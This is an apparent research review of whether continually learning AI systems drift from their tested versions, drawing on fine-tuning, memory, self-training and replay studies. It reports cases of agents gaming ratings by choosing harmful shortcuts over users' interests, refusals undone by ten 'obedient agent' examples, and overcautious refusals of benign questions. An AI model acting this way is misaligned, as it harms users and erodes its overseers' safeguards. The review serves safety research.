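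M_new = (1 − α) M − η ∇ℓ(M), where ℓ(M) = ‖M(key) − value‖²

M is the memory's weights, η controls how fast the memory learns, and α controls how fast it forgets. For example, a memory with a single weight of 3 returns 3 for a key of 1. If the value is 5, the gradient is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.05, the new weight is 0.95 × 3 + 0.4 = 3.25, which is closer to 5. If the value were 3, the gradient would be zero and the memory would only fade slightly. Surprising text therefore changes the memory more than expected text does.

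Titans learns η and α during ordinary training before release, so developers don't set them by hand. This training teaches the model how to produce keys and values, how strongly to update and how quickly to forget, so its procedure for learning is itself learned before release.

In Hope, a later design by the same researchers, the parts that produce keys and values and set the speed of learning also change as the model reads, whereas in Titans they are fixed after pretraining. Hope also replaces the model's other fixed blocks with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds, so that new information can move from the fast blocks into the slow ones. According to Knoche, almost all of Hope's weights can change within a session.

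The learning-rule argument's first premise still holds for Titans, since its memory learns by gradient descent. The second premise, that fine-tuning results apply, is much weaker. Fine-tuning on insecure code trains a model to write insecure code, whereas the loss for the Titans memory only trains it to recall what it has read. The fixed weights in the rest of the model determine how the model uses what is recalled. This is closer to giving the model more text than to training it on new behaviour, so the character-based explanation of emergent misalignment might not apply. Results from placing bad examples in a model's context could be a better guide.

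Hope is even harder to predict, because what it reads may change how it learns. After a week of reading, a copy may respond to a given text differently from how it did in testing. The learning procedure that Belrose wanted to test before release could therefore change after the test.

A learned rule could help safety in one respect, though. Developers train it before release, so they could in principle also train it to ignore or forget certain kinds of lesson, and evaluators could check the result by feeding the model long streams of text. The experiments Knoche describes instead measured how well the models recalled facts in long documents and whether they could learn a second rare language without forgetting the first.

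These designs were also small when Knoche wrote about them in 2026. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, and the largest version of Hope built from scratch had 1.3 billion. The researchers also fitted Hope's multi-speed blocks into an existing Llama model with about 8 billion. If a company cleared the memory after each session, Titans would count as a fixed model with an unusual context window. It would be a learning system only if the company kept the changed weights, which Knoche expects could be worthwhile for large business customers.

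## How long does a model stay close to the version that was tested?

The starting-point argument assumes that a little learning changes a system's behaviour only a little. The simplest way to test this is to ask a model the same questions before and after a single round of further training. Researchers have done this many times, mostly on open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The models usually keep their general abilities but often become less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes after very little training.

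### What closeness guarantees

A common measure of how far apart two models are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt it is

D = Σ P_new(y) ln [P_new(y) / P_old(y)]

where the sum runs over every possible response y. D is zero if both models give every response the same probability. It grows as the new model favours responses that were unlikely from the old one. Suppose the tested coding assistant refuses a malware request 98% of the time and complies 2% of the time, and that after some learning the figures are 90% and 10%. If we count only those two responses, D is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.98) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.02), or about 0.084. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

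A small divergence limits how much more often anything can go wrong. Let p be the probability of some failure in the tested model and q its probability after learning. Then

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ D

The left side is the KL divergence that remains between the two models after we sort all responses into failures and non-failures. Sorting discards detail, so it can lower the divergence but never raise it. The bound holds for every kind of failure, including kinds nobody thought to test for.

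The table applies it to a failure that happens once in 10,000 responses from the tested model.

| Divergence from the tested model | Highest possible failure rate after learning |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 nats | 3.6 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 nats | 38 in 10,000 |
| 0.06 nats | 149 in 10,000 |
| 0.25 nats | about 480 in 10,000 |

These are upper bounds, and the real rate may not have risen at all. But the guarantee is of little use against rare failures unless the model stays very close to the tested one. Even at a divergence of 0.01 nats from the tested model, a failure could become 38 times as common.

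The divergence also has to cover whole responses, because it adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over a 200-token answer, and the ceiling for the same failure is then about 28%.

The bound's most serious limit is that it covers only the inputs evaluators tested. Suppose the two models agree exactly on 999 of every 1,000 prompts and differ by 5 nats on the other one. The average divergence is only 0.005 nats, yet the chance of failure on that one prompt could rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 60%. If evaluators tested no prompts of that kind, they would measure no divergence.

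The formula doesn't refer to weights, so evaluators could use it to compare an assistant with an empty notes file to the same assistant after six months of notes.

### What one round of training can undo

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could undo a model's safety training. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, using ten examples that recast the model as an "absolutely obedient agent". After ten passes through the examples, the model went from complying with none of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test, to complying with all of them.

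People choose such examples to do damage, and ordinary work would rarely supply ten in a row, so harmless data is a fairer test of learning in use. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Nothing in the method targeted safety, but the share of AdvBench attacks that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

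Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on film-review sentiment, news classification or school maths problems. Afterwards, an automatic classifier rated an average of 42% to 66% of responses to harmful prompts as unsafe, depending on the model. Bach and colleagues used different prompts and a different judge, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Some of the gap may also come from the training data, since two of the three tasks call for one-word answers.

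These results count against the starting-point argument as it applies to refusals, because a short round of training on harmless tasks, such as sorting news stories, made the models much more likely to answer harmful requests. In the earlier formula for refusal rates, one round of harmless training lowered Qwen's rate by about 10 percentage points. If every round caused the same drop, the formula would give no guarantee after the tenth round.

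### Basins with steep sides

Bach and colleagues draw on two explanations from 2024 for why refusals give way so easily. One, from Peng and others (a different group from the one above), concerns the geometry of the weights. Researchers start from the tested weights θ, pick a random direction d, move a distance α along it, and measure the share of attacks that succeed:

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

The share stays low for small α, then jumps at some distance. The region before the jump, where the model stays safe, is its "safety basin".

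Such a shape would make the model hard to evaluate, because an update in the middle of the basin barely changes refusals. The model would look stable in test after test, and the tests wouldn't show how near the edge is. The number d in the earlier formula, the most that one update can change the refusal rate, would be close to zero for most updates but close to its maximum for the one that crosses the edge.

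The VISAGE score summarises the size of the basin by averaging the remaining safety margin over many random directions. Bach and colleagues used it to compare three ways of choosing 3,000 training examples from Dolly: taking those with the largest gradients, taking those with gradients closest to the median, or choosing at random.

| Model and training examples | Successful attacks | VISAGE score kept | KL divergence from the original model |
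|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, before training | 2.1% | 100% | 0 |
| largest gradients | 18.4% | 62.2% | 0.25 |
| random | 12.7% | 72.6% | 0.23 |
| closest to the median | 5.8% | 83.4% | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, before training | 3.2% | 100% | 0 |
| largest gradients | 15.1% | 72.2% | 0.14 |
| random | 9.8% | 78.0% | 0.11 |
| closest to the median | 4.9% | 87.6% | 0.06 |

For each model, more attacks succeeded the further training moved it from the tested version, so closeness to that version tracks safety to some extent. The last two rows of the earlier table give the smallest and largest of these divergences. If they cover whole responses and run in the direction the bound requires, the bound would allow a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to rise to 1.5% at the smallest divergence and 4.8% at the largest.

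Training on harmless data raised attack rates by between 2 and 16 points, though, which doesn't look like the sudden drop in safety expected at the edge of a basin. The models may all have still been inside their basins, or safety may drop less sharply in the directions that real training takes than in the random directions VISAGE uses. Ten adversarial examples took a model from complete resistance to none, which fits a sudden drop much better.

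The examples with the largest gradients were harmless. Most were classification tasks or short factual questions where the expected answer was a few words and the model would have written a paragraph. So a coding assistant that learned to give its programmers one-word replies might lose more of its tendency to refuse harmful requests than one that learned their naming conventions.

### The pull back to pretraining

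The other explanation, which Ji and colleagues call "elasticity", is that an aligned model tends to spring back towards its pretrained behaviour when later training disturbs it, because its pretraining data is far larger than its alignment data. In their account, the pull from each dataset is proportional to the size of that dataset times the change in the model's divergence from it, so a dataset a million times larger pulls a million times harder for the same change. Pretraining text includes very few examples of an assistant refusing a request, so a model that springs back refuses fewer requests.

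Bach and colleagues' results partly support this. The models that trained on the largest gradients ended up further from the aligned model and closer to the pretrained one than the others did. For Qwen, the divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 nats, compared with 0.18 for the median-gradient version. However, they found only a weak tendency for large gradients to point back towards the pretrained weights, in the final layer and in different components for the two models, and they call this part preliminary. The change in answer length could also explain some of the movement, because a model that stops writing polished paragraphs sounds less like an assistant even if it isn't reverting to its pretrained state.

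Chan cites a more dramatic case, in which Jack Morris turned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, back into a "base" model, one that only continues text, by training it on a small collection of web pages. This training is much like pretraining, so the result is less surprising than the one with news classification. But it would matter a great deal for a system that kept learning during use by predicting the documents it reads.

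If elasticity pulls a model back toward its pretrained version, the restoring rate k in the drift model is positive and drift eventually stops, but it stops at a version without safety training.

### What survives inside the model

Zheng and colleagues also reversed the damage quickly. They had the original model write refusals to ten harmful requests, then trained the broken model on those ten examples. Its resistance to harmful requests rose from 0% to about 99%. Ten examples can't have taught the model from scratch what a harmful request is, so it must have kept most of that knowledge while it was complying with everything.

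They call this spurious forgetting, and they tested it in a setting where they controlled exactly what a model knew. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a degree subject, an employer and the employer's city. A new model read biographies of 100,000 of them and then learned to answer questions about the same people. Next it learned to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never read about.

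The model's accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 of 62,500 planned training steps. To see what the model still knew, the researchers paused training at many points, briefly retrained a copy on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half, whose answers it couldn't have learned from the retraining. The copy made at step 150 got nearly all of them right, and the copy made at the end of the run got 96%. The early steps had broken the link between the questions and the stored facts but left the facts in place.

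Keeping the model's lowest layers fixed during later training raised accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%. The other techniques that didn't reuse old data reached 22% at most.

Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues more broadly that catastrophic forgetting is less severe than it seems. In several studies, networks whose performance on earlier tasks had dropped still carried the information needed for those tasks in their internal activity, and retraining the output layers restored performance. Larger models and pretrained models forget less. Lampinen also points out that developers already train language models in stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

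Most of this evidence concerns abilities, such as recognising images or recalling facts. A model learns its abilities from trillions of words and its refusals from a far smaller dataset, so the scale that protects abilities may do little to protect refusals. Elasticity would even predict that scale makes refusals easier to lose. Scale also doesn't prevent every side effect, since emergent misalignment was more consistent in the largest models.

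The starting-point argument therefore applies more to the tested model's knowledge than to its behaviour. A year later, much of what the model knew is probably still inside the system, so a developer who notices a fault may be able to repair it easily. But users are exposed to the fault until it is repaired. Dangerous knowledge that the original safety training only taught the model not to use probably remains too.

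### Holding refusals in place

Instead of repairing refusals afterwards, developers can try to protect them during training. Peng and colleagues start from what a single layer of a model does. It multiplies its input h (the activity arriving from the layer below) by its weights W and applies a function f. If training changes both, the layer's output y changes by approximately

Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔW h₀)

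where W₀ and h₀ are the values in the original model and ⊙ multiplies the two sides entry by entry. The first term in the brackets comes from a change in the activity, and the second from a change in the weights. Take a layer with one weight of 2 and an input of 3, and ignore f. The output is 6. If a developer holds the weight fixed but the input drifts to 4, the output becomes 8. If the input stays at 3 but the weight drifts to 3, the output becomes 9. So a developer who wants to keep the output the same on harmful prompts has to constrain both.

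To constrain the weights, the researchers ran the original model on harmful prompts that it correctly refused and recorded the inputs X to certain layers. They then removed from every update the part that would have changed a layer's output on those inputs, so that ΔW X stayed close to zero. To constrain the activity, they used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features linked to refusing, and added a penalty to the loss that grew as those features moved away from their original values on harmful prompts. These constraints left everything else in the model free to change.

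| Model | Unsafe responses after ordinary fine-tuning | With both constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 24.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% | 10.1% |

These are averages over the same three tasks. Accuracy on the tasks was about as good as with ordinary fine-tuning. The method also held up fairly well when some of the training data was harmful. With 5% harmful examples, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe responses 10.5% of the time, against 72.7% without the constraints. With 50% harmful examples, the rates were 30.8% with the constraints and 82.0% without. Peng and colleagues say that their method consistently gives the lowest harmful scores, but rival methods beat it in a few of the tests, including news classification with Mistral and Gemma.

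This is good evidence that a model can learn something new without its refusals eroding, but weaker evidence for leaving a learning system alone. When the researchers raised the learning rate, the unsafe share climbed from 35% to 68% even with the constraints in place. They tested only explicit harmful requests, and no model above 9 billion parameters. They also list the need for access to the model's internals as a limitation, but a company that trains its own assistant already has that access.

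The constraints keep the model close to the tested version only on a chosen set of prompts, where the KL bound would require it to be close. They protect a behavior such as honesty about a deleted test only if someone thought to include prompts for it.

### A large model measured against its parent

Most of these experiments use small models and study a single behaviour. The most thorough recent account of further training on a large model is *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), from the news and legal information company Thomson Reuters. *Thomson* describes how the team spent about three months turning Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, into a model for legal, tax and news work. They didn't train it on live use, but they treated the project as continual learning. They say that evaluating such a model has to establish what changed from the starting checkpoint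 as well as how good the result is.

To track this, the researchers built a set of tests called CapTrack from only about 10% to 15% of the questions in existing benchmarks, so that they could run it repeatedly. It separately measures what a model can do, what it does by default, and how well it follows required formats. They kept other benchmarks for the final comparison.

The project began by changing the model's values, mainly its slant on contested political topics. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated politically sensitive prompts from neutral ones, and removed it from the weights. Of the many ways to make this edit, they chose the one they expected to disturb the model's other predictions least. They scored each attempt by how often the model still gave slanted answers and by its KL divergence from the original over several tokens, on prompts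 that included everyday requests and safety tests. For the same reduction in slant, their method caused between a fifth and a half as much divergence as a standard one. After a short round of preference training, the resulting model, Snowdon, had gained roughly 75 points on a 100-point scale of political balance. Its general abilities stayed within a point of where they began, and its refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

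That looks like a clear success for staying close to a tested model. The wider tests are less flattering.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B (start) | Snowdon (after the change of values) | Thomson (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Maths | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

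The robustness tests check, for instance, whether a model still warns that a court has overturned a precedent when the user wants to rely on it. Snowdon lost 17 points on adversarial testing and more than 24 on robustness. The refusal test that showed a drop of 0.8 points ran without step-by-step reasoning, while the scores in this table come from models that reason first, so both results may be accurate. Snowdon stayed close to its parent on the researchers' chosen prompts but changed a lot elsewhere. We can't tell whether the edit or the preference training caused the losses, because the search for a low divergence covered only the edit.

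Later training recovered most of the loss, so testing only the first and last models would have shown adversarial scores falling by 2.5 points and missed the larger drop in between. Chen and colleagues could keep Snowdon away from customers while they continued working, but a system that learns in use would have users during such a drop.

Its general abilities moved much less, even though the training included 200 billion tokens of new text. On eight of 13 well-known benchmarks, the final model scored within two points of the original. The largest fall was on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 54.0 to 48.3. Part of the credit belongs to the starting model itself. Training on the new text damaged skills that the original had gained in post-training, so Chen and colleagues mixed the old weights back in:

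θ_merged = (1 − a) θ_before + a θ_after

With a = 0.3, each weight moves 30% of the way from its old value to its new one. The company found that heavy training followed by a small value of a worked better than gentle training, on both legal tasks and general ability. So the tested model can be useful as an anchor even after the system has moved a long way from it. These are the company's own results, and they come from a team of up to three dozen people who tested at every stage, which is more care than most learning systems would get.

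### Why a shared starting point matters

Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from seemingly unrelated data, depends on the model's starting point. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different starting points.

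They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher model starts from weights θ₀ and takes a small training step, to θ₀ + εv. A student starts from the same θ₀ and trains to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The two models' outputs then differ by about εJv, and one gradient step on the squared difference moves the student by

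Δθ = ηε JᵀJv

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by v:

v · Δθ = ηε ‖Jv‖² ≥ 0

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. If the teacher's step lowered some loss, such as one that rewards liking owls, the student's step lowers it too or leaves it unchanged to a first approximation.

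The student can move towards the teacher overall without copying every change. If the teacher's step is v = (1, 0.5) and the numbers task has J = (1, −1), then Jv = 0.5 and the student moves in proportion to (0.5, −0.5). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of (0.5, −0.5) with v is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is positive, so the student still moves towards the teacher.

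The proof needs the teacher and student to share θ₀ so that their outputs differ only by what the teacher has just learned. If the student started from different parameters, the difference would also include everything else that separates the two models, and learning from it could move the student in any direction.

This supports the starting-point argument because it shows that the effect of new data depends on the weights being trained. Experiments on the tested model should therefore be a better guide to how its descendants respond to the same data than experiments on a competitor's model, at least early on. The result also suggests that a developer can correct a system that has drifted slightly from the tested model by training it on the tested model's outputs. By the same reasoning, each small training step should bring the system closer to the tested model, or at least take it no further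 away, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the fault. The ten refusals that restored Llama's safety came from the model's own earlier version, although they did address the fault directly.

This result also supports the critics. If ten thousand firms have assistants that all began as the same model, a bad trait in one could reach the others through training data that looks harmless. Filtering wouldn't reliably stop it, since no single example has to contain anything wrong, and a developer couldn't tell what an update would do by reading its data. The theorem covers only one small step from exactly the same weights, and doesn't establish how far two assistants have to diverge before the effect fades. Cloud and colleagues didn't see the trait transfer when they put the numbers in the model's context instead of training on them, so assistants that share only notes may not pass on traits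 this way.

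## Does drift build up over many updates, and can it be corrected?

Most of the experiments on closeness measured a model before and after one round of training. Two measurements can show that a system has drifted, but not whether the drift will speed up, continue at the same pace or level off. In the drift model, this depends on the sign of the restoring rate, k, which evaluators need at least three measurements to find.

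Suppose they test many copies of a system at the start, after n updates and after 2n updates. Drift at the start is zero. If Dₙ is the average drift after n updates, and k and the bias stay constant, then

D₂ₙ / Dₙ = 1 + (1 − k)ⁿ

If k is zero, the second n updates add as much drift as the first n, so the ratio of drift after 2n updates to drift after n is 2. A higher ratio means that drift compounds, and a lower one means that something is counteracting it. For n = 100, the ratio is 2.65 when k is −0.005 and 1.37 when k is 0.01. Refusal rates can't fall below zero, so a decline that slows near zero may only mean that few refusals are left to lose.

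### Agents that learn from their own work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves by learning from their own experience. They looked for misevolution, their term for harmful changes that arise without an attacker or deliberately harmful training data. An agent can change by four routes: its model's weights, its memory, the tools it writes or downloads, and its workflow, meaning the sequence in which it calls models and combines their answers.

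The tests of weight updates covered three methods of self-training. In Absolute-Zero, one model sets itself coding problems and then solves them. AgentGen generates practice environments and planning tasks for an agent. SEAgent, which operates a computer, practises the steps where it recently failed. Every model that trained on its own generated data became less safe, even when the data contained nothing harmful. After training, SEAgent no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites.

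The researchers also ran Absolute-Zero on two models with 7 billion parameters for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps, which could reveal the sign of k. The share of safe responses trended downward during training, which they describe as a "gradual but persistent erosion". That counts against a strong pull back to the tested model, at least over 200 steps. It doesn't show whether drift adds up or compounds, because the researchers drew smoothed curves through noisy results and both kinds of drift would look like a steady fall over so short a run.

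To test memory, they used SE-Agent (a different system, despite the name), a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. It worked on a standard set of software repairs for three rounds and distilled strategies from them. The researchers then put those strategies in its context and asked it to write harmful code. To test workflow changes, they used a program called AFlow, which spent 20 rounds improving how several calls to Qwen2.5-72B worked together on coding problems. Neither model's weights changed.

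| Route and measure | Before | After learning | After a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

To correct the drift from memory, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision. For the workflow, they told the step that chose among several answers to pay attention to safety, because it had been picking the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful. Each remedy restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. A round of safety training after self-training also helped little. It raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below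 its level before self-training.

In the memory experiment, notes from ordinary repair work nearly halved a large model's refusal rate. However, the experiment compared an agent with notes to one without, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the strategies in the notes and how much from having any extra text about coding in the context.

The tool results are harder to interpret as drift because there was no earlier, safer state to compare them with. Agents wrote a tool for one harmless task and then reused it on a riskier one, such as unpacking an archive that might overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. When the agents judged software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, the best model rejected only 7.3%. A prompt to check for safety before judging raised that rate to 69%.

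### A single event can be enough

Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models 40 invented case histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each of which rewarded a shortcut. In one, reassuring patients had always earned good feedback, and the agent given that history told a patient with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. With these histories in memory, top models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the shortcut over the user's real interests in more than 60% of cases, while no model did so without them. The result shows that misleading memories can cause this behavior, but because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, it doesn't show how often ordinary work produces such memories.

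A simulated customer service agent then built its own memory over 100 rounds and was tested on ten queries every ten rounds. It stayed safe until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had refunded an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and drawn the lesson that refunds bring good ratings.

No constant k describes that pattern. Evaluators would have had no warning from the first five tests, and the formula for D₂ₙ / Dₙ would not have helped them, because the drift came from one event rather than many small steps. This resembles Herd's worry about one conclusion that changes a great deal. But the experiment was small. It used one model, and with ten queries a single changed answer moves the rate by ten points.

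Long sessions can cause milder drift even without saved notes. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, tested 23 models from 10 organisations and found that some drifted substantially from their usual assistant persona. Compacting the session (shortening its history to save space) didn't reliably reverse the drift, but adding an "anchor" moved all 23 models back towards that persona. The models were reading another system's transcript, though, so it is unknown how far each would drift in its own session.

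### Four tasks in a row

Bach and colleagues, whose single-round results showed that examples with large gradients do the most damage, also trained three models on four tasks in sequence: everyday instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. They turned their finding into a filter. For each batch of training data, it works in three steps:

1. Compute the loss on every example and drop any that lies more than one standard deviation from the average, which leaves about 68% of them.
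2. Compute the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the examples closest to the median size, a fifth of the original batch.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four stages of training.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
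| Penalty on KL divergence from the aligned model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate directions for each task (O-LoRA) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Median gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

The filter needs no collection of safe examples, which helps a firm that has only its own work to train on. The filter matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on average task performance. Choosing the smallest gradients was safer still but lowered task scores by one or two points. The filter increases the computation needed by 51%.

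These averages can't show the sign of k. For LLaMA-3.1, the attack rate under ordinary fine-tuning averaged 44.2% with a standard deviation of 22.5 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the four stages. Safety clearly changed a lot from stage to stage, but the average doesn't show whether it got worse each time. The researchers also made everyday instructions the first task because these instructions reduce excessive refusals, so part of the early change was intended.

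A filter of this kind makes each update less harmful but doesn't undo the harm from earlier ones. In the drift model, it reduces the bias and the noise but doesn't change k. To make drift level off, a developer needs a correction that gets stronger the further the system has drifted.

### Rehearsing the refusals

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats refusing harmful requests as an old task that a model forgets when it learns a new one. Researchers have studied this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, for years, and the paper tests six of their methods on language models.

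They first trained a model on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that merely look harmful. They then fine-tuned it on data of the kind a customer might upload: school maths problems, film reviews to classify, or Python code. The most reliable method was dark experience replay (DER). Before the customer's data arrives, the developer stores some harmful requests together with the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. During later training, the model revisits the stored requests and minimises

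L = L_user + λ ‖f(x) − z‖²

L_user is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, f(x) is the model's current logits for a stored request x, z is the stored logits, and λ sets how much the old behaviour counts.

Suppose that for a malware request only two tokens matter, "Sorry" and "Sure", and the tested model gave them scores (logits) of 5 and 1, so "Sorry" had a probability of 98%. After some weeks of learning, the scores are 3 and 2, and the probability is 73%. The penalty is λ × [(3 − 5)² + (2 − 1)²] = 5λ, and training now pushes both scores back towards their old values. Storing the logits instead of only the text of the refusal preserves how strongly the tested model preferred "Sorry", as well as the fact that it was the right answer.

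The table shows some of the results for Llama-2-7B when the customer's data was harmless.

| Method | Successful attacks after maths | After film reviews | After code | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |

A-GEM also stores safety examples but uses them differently. At each step it compares the gradient on the customer's data, g, with the gradient on the stored examples, s. If the two conflict (g · s < 0), it replaces g with

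g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

With g = (1, −1) and s = (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (1, 0), so the model still learns in the direction that doesn't affect safety. A-GEM stops an update from raising the loss on the stored examples, at least for small steps, but it has no term that undoes earlier damage. DER's penalty has a gradient proportional to f(x) − z, which grows as the model's output f(x) moves away from the stored output z, so by design DER has a positive restoring rate on the stored examples.

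This difference may explain the results when the researchers mixed harmful examples into the customer's data. With 10% harmful examples in the maths data, attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 16.6% with A-GEM and 2.3% with DER. With 30%, they succeeded 84.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.8% with DER. The stored examples amounted to only 5% of the customer's data, or 250 for the maths problems, and using 50 worked nearly as well, with an attack success rate of 3.5%. DER also worked on Mistral-7B and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

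Slightly fewer attacks succeeded against another method, Lisa, than against DER on the poisoned maths and code data, but Lisa solved fewer maths problems. A third method, which matches the model's internal activity on the customer's data and stores no safety examples, looked about as good as DER with 10% harmful data. But its attack rates there are the same to the decimal as with clean data on all three tasks, which suggests an error in one set of results. With 20% harmful data, its attack rate jumped to 55.6%.

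The main drawback of DER is excessive caution. The DER models refused 9% to 16% of questions that only look harmful, compared with about 1% for models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same poisoned data. An assistant at a security firm would get many such questions. Pulling a model back towards the tested version is good only if the tested version's behaviour was right for the job.

DER's success also helps to explain why a KL penalty had so little effect in Bach and colleagues' experiments, and why EWC's benefits were so uneven. DER applies its penalty directly to harmful requests, while those methods restrain the model more generally. But like Peng and colleagues' constraints, DER protects only the behaviour that someone thought to include.

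Alssum and colleagues measured safety only before and after training on one customer's task. They found that a penalty that grows as the model moves further from its original version worked for that one update. In theory, the same penalty should make drift level off over hundreds of updates, but their experiment didn't test this.

### A dip between two checks

A method that preserves a model's refusals by the end of training may still let them weaken temporarily along the way. In 2022, De Lange and colleagues tested image-recognition networks after every training step, while most researchers tested only at the end of each task. Performance on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began, then largely recovered. They named this the stability gap and found it with replay, weight penalties and other common methods for reducing forgetting.

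DER's formula shows how this can happen. At the start of a new task, the model still outputs exactly the stored logits, so f(x) − z is zero and the penalty has no gradient. The first steps therefore follow only the new task, and the penalty starts pulling the model back only after its outputs have changed.

A toy model illustrates this. It has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. The old task requires a and b to be equal, and the new task requires a to be 1. Setting both weights to 1 satisfies both tasks, so the model can learn the new task without permanently forgetting the old one. Training uses a learning rate of 0.1 and minimises ½(a − 1)² + ½(a − b)², where the second term is the rehearsal of the old task.

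| Updates | a | b | Error on the old task (a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

An evaluator who tested this model only at the start and after 100 updates would find almost no change, but its error after eight updates was 0.29. Adversarial scores dropped temporarily in a similar way, on a larger scale, during Thomson Reuters' project.

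De Lange and colleagues studied much smaller networks, so a language model's refusals may not dip by the same amount. Whether users encounter these dips depends on how the system updates. Cursor releases a new version of Composer only after training ends, so users never encounter the dips within a training cycle. If a system's weights changed while people were using it, they would encounter every dip.

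### What to pull the system back towards

The survey *Beyond Static Models* by Chen and colleagues gives a general formula for aligning a model again and again as people's preferences change:

L = L_pref⁽ᵗ⁾(θ) + λ R(π_θ, π_<t) − γ M_<t

L_pref⁽ᵗ⁾ is the loss on the current preferences at stage t. R is a penalty that grows as the model's present behaviour, π_θ, departs from its earlier behaviour, π_<t. M is an optional term for stored records of past preferences. λ and γ set how much each part counts. Several methods fit this pattern, including COPR, which keeps a model close to the best behaviour from each earlier stage while it learns new preferences.

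Whether a penalty stops drift can depend on which earlier version it compares the system with. Suppose ordinary work pushes a system 0.01 towards danger at each update, on the scale where 1 is dangerous. A penalty for departing from the previous version might halve each step, so the system would reach 1 after 200 updates instead of 100. A penalty for departing from the tested model, strong enough to remove 5% of the total drift at each update, would stop the system at 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. Only the second penalty makes k positive. Many common safeguards, including the clipping term in proximal policy optimisation, compare each version with the one just before it.

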